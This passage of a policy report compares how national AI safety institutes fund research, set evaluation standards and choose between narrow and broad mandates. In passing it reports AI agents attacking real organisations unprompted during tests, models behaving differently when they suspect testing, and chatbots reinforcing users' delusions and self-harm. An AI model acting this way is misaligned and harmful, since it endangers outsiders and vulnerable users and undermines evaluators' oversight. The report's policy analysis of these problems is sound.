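| Grants | 33 projects a year | 22 person-years; no project finished | 286 person-years; 132 projects finished |
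| Computing | 380 GPUs running all year | Many experiments, if someone else pays the researchers | Five times as much computing, but no team and no equipment |

The example assumes that junior academics cost about half as much as government staff, so grants buy more work over five years. But a government cannot reassign academics when its priorities change, and many projects will produce nothing a tester can use. If one project in ten yields a usable method, the government gets 13 methods in five years, with none in the first year.

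Doubling salaries to compete with industry would cut the team from 40 to about 27, and paying five times the original salary would cut it to 13. The Federation also expects evaluations and experiments to require millions of dollars a year in computing. Spending $3 million on computing would leave enough for 28 researchers at the original salary and nothing for grants.

The 380 rented GPUs fall within the range the Federation suggests for its secure cluster, but a rented machine would not be secure enough to hold a secret model's weights. A small institute would do better to buy computing for its existing team and borrow secure facilities when it needs them.

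### Skill, breadth and speed

A body that only gives grants may lack the skill to judge them. US rules address this risk for national laboratories by requiring an agency that wants to create a federally funded center to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. The Federation proposes that the US center help oversee the new laboratory, so the government would still need its own experts if it built one.

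Britain uses its staff in a similar way. Researchers at the UK institute helped shortlisted applicants improve their Alignment Project proposals before outside experts reviewed them. Canada relies on CIFAR, whose programme directors are academics. CIFAR may choose projects as well as a ministry would, or better, but officials still have to decide what the results mean for policy, and the NRC's new lab should help them do so. Canada can also draw on British expertise. In October 2026 the two countries agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

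A body that only employs its own researchers gets few ideas from outside. Professors of economics at Yale and MIT are unlikely to join the British civil service, but they did apply for government grants. The number of applications does not show that the ideas are good, since researchers apply wherever there is funding. Still, nobody yet knows which field will produce a reliable way to control advanced AI, so it makes sense to fund several. The case for grants is weaker when the next step is clear, such as building a harder cyber range, because a staff team can do that itself.

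Grants are also slow for a field in which models change every few months. The Alignment Project took seven months from launch to first awards. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would nearly triple at the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026. The systemic safety grants were first announced in May 2024, and the UK government planned to make awards in February 2025, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

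But the Challenge Fund's published timetable allows eight to ten weeks from first application to decision, so some of this delay is avoidable. Delay also harms some research less than others. An assessment of 11 particular models starts to go out of date when their developers release new ones, whereas a sound method for estimating rare failures could remain useful for years. Grants are therefore much better suited to finding new methods than to studying the latest models.

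In-house staff can change direction more easily than researchers funded by even a fast grant programme. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK institute could reassign its own staff to make its tests safer. A grant holder who finds a more urgent question halfway through a project may have to renegotiate payment milestones before pursuing it.

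## What can a standards body do that a tester cannot?

A standards body can influence how other organizations test, including companies and auditors that the government never supervises, while a tester's findings apply to the models it has examined. Common methods matter because testers can get different results from the same model. For instance, if two testers allow an agent different amounts of computing power and do not report it, nobody can fairly compare their scores.

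Work on standards often starts with vocabulary. In November 2026 NIST published a draft glossary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, announced in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The glossary sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, and NIST intends later standards to use the same terms.

American documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health, applies the term to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An American "SI" standard can therefore apply to ordinary software.

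Once the terms are clear, the body decides what to measure, gathers experts and companies, writes a draft, invites comments and publishes a revised text. It usually cannot make anyone use the result. Consultation helps it find mistakes and persuade the people who would have to apply the text.

### One guide, from draft to use

The US center's guide to automated benchmarks is an example of this process. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software gives to a model and then marks. In December 2025 the center discussed good practice in such tests with people from industry and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state AI bodies. On 30 January 2026 the center published a draft of the guide, NIST AI 800-2.

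According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects the center's experience of evaluating frontier models with American companies. It is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, and its three parts cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science later built on this draft in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guide, the tester first defines that ability precisely and notes what the definition leaves out. The tester then looks for a suitable benchmark and checks whether it is hard enough to distinguish the best models and whether a model may have seen the answers in training.

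A tester needs to score every model's answers in the same way. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. If software scores the answers, the tester should compare a sample of its scores with human judgements.

The center allowed 60 days for comments on its draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked it to consider the reliability of AI agents as well as their accuracy. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, but wanted NIST to strengthen and expand the guide. The center did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may struggle to tell which ones change the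 text.

Other bodies started using the draft before it was final. In February NIST (2026) reported that the network had reached a preliminary consensus on evaluation, which reflected much of the center's work, including the draft. In July the network published its own guide for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. Within six months, an American draft had shaped advice from a ten-member network that includes the EU, Japan and Kenya. But the July guide still linked to the first draft, and NIST's list of the center's news, which runs to late November, shows no final version.

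The two guides differ even in their terminology. The network uses "capability elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, while the American draft uses "performance optimisation".

The network's guide also leaves out many of the tests that matter most to governments, including attacks on safeguards, studies of what a model tends to do unprompted, and experiments on how much a model helps a human user (uplift). For agents, it mostly refers readers elsewhere. The guide would therefore have been little help in designing the UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra. The US center began to fill one of these gaps on 24 November with its draft on uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

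### The US center and the Japanese institute

NIST describes the US center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The center works on guidelines and voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators. It also leads unclassified evaluations of a few national security risks, and develops methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

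The center's duties to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome and to promote American dominance of international standards could interfere with its technical work. Other countries have good reason to adopt an American test method if it is the best available, but less if they suspect the center wrote it to protect American companies. So far, the other members of the network have been willing to build on the center's draft.

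Japan's institute is closer to a pure coordinator. In 2025 it linked 12 ministries and five public organisations, with a council led by the Cabinet Office to consider policy (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Its partners for joint research include RIKEN, a large national research institute, so it does not have to build a big laboratory of its own. Its publications include guides to evaluation, red teaming and data quality, and a "crosswalk" for Japan's AI guidelines for business (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). A crosswalk matches the terms of one set of guidelines to those of another, so that a company can see where they overlap.

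The institute does organise some testing, largely to improve methods. In one task force, member organisations tried out evaluation tools and reported problems (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The task force concluded that businesses first need comprehensive guidelines, and that tools are one way of following them.

A separate working group planned trial evaluations for particular industries in the 2025 financial year. It would then build shared evaluation infrastructure and align it with international standards, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026).

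None of this work requires early access to a frontier model, so a country without much influence over the leading AI companies could copy it. But a government that does only this kind of work must rely on other governments or the developers to find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Governments can use their purchasing power to encourage companies to follow a standard. In March 2026 the US center agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems. The work supports USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests before agencies deploy the systems. If agencies come to expect particular results, companies that want federal customers will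 have a strong reason to provide them, even though no law requires it.

Private buyers can do much the same. A bank's contract could require its supplier to test a model according to a named standard. If the supplier skips the tests, the bank can sue for breach of contract.

Standards can also matter in court when no contract mentions them. If someone harmed by an AI system sues the developer for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and it can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard. A developer that ignored the standard will have to explain why, though following it doesn't guarantee a win. This effect is slow and uncertain because it depends on which cases reach court.

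More directly, policymakers can make a standard binding by referring to it in regulation, as Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The EU has a milder version, harmonised standards. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write a standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that its method is good enough.

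Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are leading this work for the EU AI Act. A code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with it.

Such arrangements give standards committees considerable influence over what a law means in practice. Industry leads most of these committees, and Fort warns that companies could capture the process. A state institute with its own experts can challenge a company's claim that a stricter test is impossible, which a ministry official without technical training would find hard.

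### Three routes into international standards

Fort, who also co-wrote the 2024 study of the first institutes, thinks the institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they combine technical staff with government authority. Fort compares three ways of doing it:

| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes in allied countries agree standards among themselves | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
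| The US and China negotiate, perhaps with the allied countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Institutes advise their countries' delegations to the global standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The third route is through a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Each country has one representative body at ISO, usually its national standards organisation, so an institute can only advise that body or try to get one of its own experts nominated to a working group. The representatives mostly know more about standards than about AI, so Fort rates this route low on expertise.

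Countries can use more than one route. Allied institutes could write a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC, which would give other countries a say before it became an international standard.

The allied route has made the most progress since Fort wrote. The network's July guide is only advice, but it shows that institutes can agree on a text fairly quickly. Fort said the UK institute would need a wider mandate to take on standards, and the British government has since given it a role in them. The route through Washington and Beijing looks harder than it did in 2024. China is not a member of the network, and Chinese officials have little reason to welcome a partner whose stated aim is American dominance.

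Fort's example for the global route, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), also looks premature. A NIST plan that Fort cites lists it among the subjects that need more basic research before anyone can standardise them.

### Is the science ready?

Many people would say the same of AI evaluation as a whole. When NIST published its benchmark draft, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In its 2025 outline for a broader standard on AI testing, NIST asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization".

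A premature standard can do harm because companies may keep running an approved test after it stops measuring anything useful. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring leads testers to favour abilities that a machine can easily mark. If a standard reinforced that habit, a whole industry could end up measuring the same wrong thing.

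Formal standards are also slow to change. ISO and IEC typically revise theirs every five years, although a committee can start sooner. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the rate the UK institute estimated in February 2026, it will double almost 13 times in that period. A test of fixed difficulty would probably be useless long before its first revision.

These are good reasons not to standardise the tasks themselves, but weaker reasons to delay rules on procedure. For example, a tester should disclose how much computing an agent could use, whatever the model or the difficulty of the tasks. NIST took a flexible approach in its August 2026 draft framework, which helps organisations design their own evaluations in four stages (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

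NIST has also tried to shorten the formal process by writing "zero drafts", early texts for others to develop into standards. In 2025 it published the outline of a zero draft on AI testing and said it intended the draft to fit with ISO and IEC standards.

Interim guidance can appear much faster than a formal standard. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents, as Hale (2026) reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. They published them about three months after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during the UK institute's exercise.

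Shared software and test sets can spread a method without any committee. Testers who use the same benchmark in the same way can compare their scores directly. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Singapore's evaluation software, Moonshot, and the UK institute's Inspect both come with many public benchmarks installed.

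The drawback is that a popular tool's default settings can become the usual practice without anyone consulting the people affected.

A standards body can work quickly and consult others but still produce a standard that does no good. A January 2026 report from NIST sketches a way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals, which include encouraging innovation, reducing harm and building public trust.

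### Should whoever writes the test also judge by it?

The UK institute often designs a test, runs it and reports the result. This is fairly harmless while the result is only advice, but it matters more when the result gives a model official status, as it can under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role, and an earlier draft did not mention its director, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order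 after postponement last month* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

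In early August a White House official said the framework had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

A developer can refuse to give early access, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The agency may not tell the developer the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the government will miss risks if major developers stay out or the review is too short. The NSA could therefore label a model without the developer's consent and without the access it needs to label it correctly. The order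 also relies on existing budgets, and the Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. If the benchmark is faulty, every decision based on it may be wrong in the same way.

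Liu slightly overstates how much power one person holds, since the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmark and the director has to consult others. But all of them work for the same administration, and outside researchers cannot repeat a classified test.

The NSA also has an interest in where the threshold is set. It gathers foreign intelligence, and in a memorandum of 5 June the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants early access to powerful models has a reason to set the threshold low. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

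Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving the security of cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

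Outside assessment would take more time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. The centers do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. So they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

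There are also reasonable grounds for keeping tests secret. A model trained on a test's questions may score higher than it should, so the network's guide suggests keeping questions or answers private. The evaluation programme that NIST launched in July 2026 does this by using test data that models have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For cyber tests, published tasks could also reveal weaknesses that the NSA knows how to exploit, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

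These arguments justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding which kinds of ability the test covers, who checked it or how often it has been wrong. Tech Policy Press criticised the order for such gaps in transparency and accountability. The government could narrow these gaps by having NIST write and publish the general method while the NSA applied it with secret tasks. Outside experts could then check the reasoning behind the test without seeing the tasks.

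## Should it cover only extreme risks from frontier models, or wider harms to society?

Before anyone writes a test, a government has to decide which harms its safety body should look for. International agreements give little guidance. In Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but each interprets that phrase for itself, according to *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a study by the think tank ICFG.

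A narrow mandate covers severe harms that the most capable models could cause or help people cause, usually serious cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI. A broad mandate adds biased decisions, fraud, synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound and video), effects on children and other users, and failures of ordinary AI products, such as a tool that sorts job applications.

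The choice of harms is partly separate from the choice of systems. A body could study bias only in frontier models, or study fraud using whatever software criminals use. This matters for cost, because a body could manage to test a few frontier models for one more harm but could not check every AI product on sale.

### Where the bodies stand

The UK institute initially planned to examine a wide range of harms from a small number of AI systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would focus on the most advanced AI. Its early evaluations would cover misuse, loss of control, the strength of safeguards and "societal impacts", which included psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and effects on democracy. The government expected to do some of the work on societal impacts after models were on the market, using usage data and incident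 reports.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name and stated scope on 14 February 2025. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But it gained a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, both of which belong to the broad list. The government had therefore redrawn the mandate around security and crime rather than dividing extreme harms from ordinary ones.

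UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact criticised the change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its record partly supports him. None of the titles on AISI's blog from before the announcement is about bias, so the government mostly dropped a promise of future work.

Three months later, UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explained how the institute chooses subjects. It gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Its six areas are cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Societal resilience was new in 2025, so the institute expanded its work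 on society in the same year that ministers narrowed their description of it.

Its work on human influence most clearly extends beyond extreme risks. The researchers study persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that users do not notice. They also planned to test whether people who take a model's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The narrow mandate partly justifies this work, because the institute regards the ability to deceive people as one of the steps that could lead to loss of control.

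Some of this work has made a feared harm look smaller. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, the AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It then found in an experiment that chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. The institute acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise, but a government considering rules for election chatbots would want to know about both results.

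The US center has narrowed its scope more than its British counterpart. When the Commerce Department announced the original institute in 2023, the institute's tasks included developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The center now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to security.

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists impersonation and fraud using synthetic content alongside dangerous systems and systems that hinder human oversight. Khan's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the government also named disinformation campaigns and election interference at the institute's launch.

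The Korean institute's focus is narrower than its stated task suggests. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes that task as evaluating the risks of "AI models or systems". But the examples in Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* are models that could help make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the institute the general task of researching AI safety risks, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, so the institute could probably cover wider harms without a new law.

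Singapore's institute studies the safety of AI-generated content as well as of models, and the remit of India's institute includes bias, deepfakes and privacy. *Astra* (2026), an Indian white paper on AI in public digital services, sorts risks in fields such as schooling and digital lending into 37 classes but leaves out catastrophic risks because they "remain speculative" in India's current use of AI.

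### The case for a narrow mandate

Brookings, a Washington think tank, made an American version of the case in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). It wanted Congress to make the US institute permanent and have it test for "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety. It would have left out AI escaping human control, which it regarded as a science-fiction distraction. That judgement looks much weaker after the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests without being told to. Nobody permanently lost control of an AI system, but loss of control is now a practical enough subject to test.

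Supporters of a narrow mandate usually start with the shortage of experts. If an institute has an unreleased model for two weeks, any time an engineer spends on biased outputs is unavailable for cyber tests. This argument is strong where the two kinds of work need the same people, but weaker for the psychologists and social scientists who study chatbot users, since they could not build a cyber range. Some tools also serve both purposes. The UK institute used Petri to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders, and other researchers have used the tool to simulate chatbot users with mental illness.

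Another argument for a narrow scope is that nobody else can test for these dangers. The British government wrote in 2023 that only governments can evaluate national security risks, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. This argument is convincing for biological and chemical weapons. But outside specialists such as METR and Apollo Research also study loss of control, and in the United States the NSA leads the classified cyber assessments. If applied strictly, the argument therefore supports an even shorter list of risks than the usual one.

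Another argument for a narrow mandate, that it makes success easier to judge, holds for only some extreme risks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model either finds the protected data or does not, but tests for loss of control are much harder to interpret because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Some wider harms are easier to measure than loss of control. Since 2017, for example, NIST has ranked facial recognition software by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, according to Brookings.

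Extreme risks and wider harms differ mainly in how far people agree about what to do with a test result. Almost everyone wants a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent. People disagree about how large a gap in accuracy between racial groups is tolerable, and even more about whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is biased. An institute that avoids such questions makes fewer political enemies, which may help it survive a change of government. That is a reasonable aim, but it has little to do with how serious the harms are.

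Ministers add that other parts of government already deal with the other harms. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Neither is a regulator, and the challenge supports the development of ways to reduce bias without obliging any company to use them. The government has also since split up the department.

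The argument for leaving wider harms to sector regulators works better for some products than for others. Financial regulators oversee a bank's lending software, and medical regulators oversee a hospital's diagnostic tool. But people use the same chatbot for medical advice, homework help and companionship, and no single sector regulator is responsible for all of these uses.

### The case for a broad mandate

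In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, criticised the UK institute's approach after its first six months. After speaking to dozens of evaluation specialists in companies, universities and civil society, the organisation concluded that tests of models were useful for exploring what they could do, but could not show that products built on them were safe.

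It gave three reasons. Developers can make a model look better by choosing favourable tests. A small change to a product can override safety features that testers had checked. Most fundamentally, safety depends on where and how people use a system. A regulator testing a car engine knows roughly what drivers will do with it, whereas someone testing GPT-4 cannot foresee every app other companies will build on it.

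Testing in context matters for most harms to society, but less for dangerous abilities. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen, testers can rule out that danger for many products at once, unless someone trains the model further or connects it to better tools. Testing in context also never finishes, because every new product and group of users is a new setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that this would be expensive. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, while the UK's AI safety institute has £66 million.

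Advocates of a broad mandate also point to people whom AI is already harming. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms among adults and minors who used chatbots. A government that tests only for future catastrophes may neglect these people. The usual reply is that one successful biological attack could kill more people than all these cases together. Both points can be true, so it is sensible to ask what a testing institute could add for each group. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice mainly needs the police and the bank. But a tester can find out which systems will clone a voice on request, and the UK institute agreed in February 2026 to study voice AI with the company ElevenLabs.

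The claim that a broad mandate wins more public support is harder to check. Kyle wrote that narrowing the institute's scope brought it "into line with public expectations", but cited no survey. One of the institute's own surveys, of more than a thousand people, suggests that the public also cares about how AI behaves in everyday use. Most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

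*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers indirect evidence by rating six ways of governing AI, including the UK institute's pre-deployment testing, on six qualities drawn from political theory. Legitimacy, meaning that officials justify decisions in terms the affected people could accept, was under strain more consistently than resilience to shocks. But Rost made all the ratings alone and treats the pattern as a hypothesis. Covering more harms would not necessarily improve legitimacy, because an institute that ruled on political bias in chatbots might lose as many supporters as it gained.

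The most practical argument for a wider remit is that some regulators have legal powers but few people who can test an AI model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to help these regulators develop tests for particular products, and to also cover systems that are not at the frontier. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government was trying out itself, such as Red Box, and studying their effects on the officials who used them. It also wanted the UK institute to have new legal powers.

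The UK institute has since answered part of this criticism by running trials with real users and, in 2026, analysing 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what people use agents for. But its published work is still mostly about cyber risks, safeguards and evaluation methods, and none of its blog titles up to late October 2026 mentions a project with a sector regulator.

### Wider work without a longer list of harms

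A more recent argument for expansion starts from the institute's insecure access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Tech Policy Press, 17 November 2026) that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers.

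Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to support Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for other companies. The institute would keep improving Inspect, its free evaluation software, so that new firms would not have to build their own. It would also help the government set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing organisations, could then approve firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's remit and would need a political decision.

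They also want the institute to do more research on neglected security problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Britain could act as a neutral mediator on these problems because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

This plan changes whom the institute serves more than which harms it studies. An assurance firm might use Inspect to check a hospital's AI tool while the institute's staff continued to work on cyberattacks. It would also make the institute less vulnerable to another dispute with Washington, since nobody needs a developer's permission to test a product already on sale. But someone with medical knowledge would still have to write the part of the test that defines a safe answer to a patient, which Inspect cannot supply.

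Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, and give research funding as an example of work to avoid. The institute has already awarded grants to 60 projects through the Alignment Project, so following their advice would mean giving up existing work. They expect less emphasis on pre-release testing to free up capacity, but it could also make recruitment harder, because access to unreleased models helps the institute attract staff.

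### A hard case: chatbots and delusions

Suppose families report that a popular chatbot has encouraged relatives' delusions or talk of self-harm. This case is realistic. The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found chatbots had reinforced delusional thinking, returned users' romantic feelings and sometimes encouraged violent thoughts. At least one of the users died by suicide.

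The harm often builds up slowly. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, give the example of a user who believes the neighbours are spying on them. The chatbot agrees, the user feels understood and shares more elaborate suspicions, and the chatbot agrees again. Each reply may look kind, and a test that searches for forbidden content could pass the whole conversation because no single message contains instructions for anything dangerous.

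To study such conversations, the researchers had an AI model play 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five conditions, such as psychosis, mania or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky action. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A second AI system scored the replies on 13 kinds of mental-health risk, and a psychiatrist checked its scoring.

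Overall risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania, and it tended to rise as the conversation went on. Grok 4 had the worst scores and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. The kinds of risk also traded off against one another, so fixing one problem may make another worse. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) reports a similar ranking from a test of five chatbots by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely.

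The University of Oxford says it led the 810-conversation study with University College London and the UK institute. The February 2026 preprint lists no author from the institute, so the institute may have joined later. Oxford also reports that replacing one bad reply early in a conversation made the later replies safer, which is useful for developers to know. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

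The UK institute could therefore examine this case even with its security mandate. Other bodies would treat it differently if they followed the wording of their remits:

| Body | What it would probably examine | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Nothing, unless the chatbot also posed a security risk | Almost the whole problem |
| Korean institute | Manipulation that helps a model evade human oversight | Manipulation of a lonely or delusional user |
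| UK institute | General patterns across models, through simulations and trials | The facts of a particular death, and the design of a particular product |
| Canadian institute | Safeguards for companion chatbots, through research grants | Problems in a product released last month |
| A body with a fully broad mandate | Incidents, products and effects on children, together with health and consumer regulators | How common the harm is, unless companies share usage data |

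In the United States, work on wider harms falls to universities, courts and state governments. Virginia's report shows that a state can gather evidence without a testing institute. But the report could establish only that the harms it examined were correlated with chatbot use, and it found little scientific evidence about minors.

Better evidence requires data from real people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials that varied how strongly a model was steered to form a bond with its users. Users became most attached at a moderate setting. A month of daily conversations on emotional and personal subjects did not improve users' emotional health. DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm.

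Even a body with a broad remit would struggle to establish what caused a harm. Two users can write the same sentence when one is joking and the other is becoming ill, so researchers need to follow what happens to people after they close the chat. That takes months, clinical skill, consent and cooperation from developers, who hold the records.

The UK AI Security Institute's criteria only partly support its work on chatbot dependence. The problem could be widespread. The institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily. A government body is also well placed to run large trials that companies might avoid. But it is doubtful that the most advanced AI makes the problem worse, because newer chatbots mostly did better in the simulations. An institute that worked only on problems made worse by the most advanced AI might stop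 work on chatbots while older or worse-designed products were still hurting people.

### Designs in between

One compromise is for the body's own staff to concentrate on extreme risks while its grants also cover wider harms. Britain already does some of this. In *Navigating the uncharted*, UK AISI's societal resilience team lists overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and financial instability as subjects it both studies itself and funds through the Challenge Fund. But grants work too slowly to deal with a product that is already harming people.

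*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, proposes a different division of labour. The Korean institute would test AI systems in use in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings. Each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field. The health ministry, for example, could decide how many missed diagnoses were acceptable, and the institute would count them. This leaves disputed value judgements with officials who answer for them. But an institute with few testers could spend all its time on systems used in hospitals and banks, and have none left for frontier models.

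An institute that keeps a narrow remit but lends its testers to regulators avoids some of that danger. In the chatbot case, a health or online safety regulator would ask the institute for a small team for perhaps three months. The regulator would provide incident reports and clinical advice, and use any legal power it had to demand records. The testers would build a set of simulated conversations, show the regulator's staff how to run them on each new version of the product, and then return to their usual work. The regulator would decide what to do about the results.

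Britain's criminal misuse team already works in a similar way, combining the institute's testers with the Home Office's knowledge of crime. The arrangement need not be large. A tenth of the institute's technical staff would be about ten people, nearly as many as the whole US institute had in 2024.

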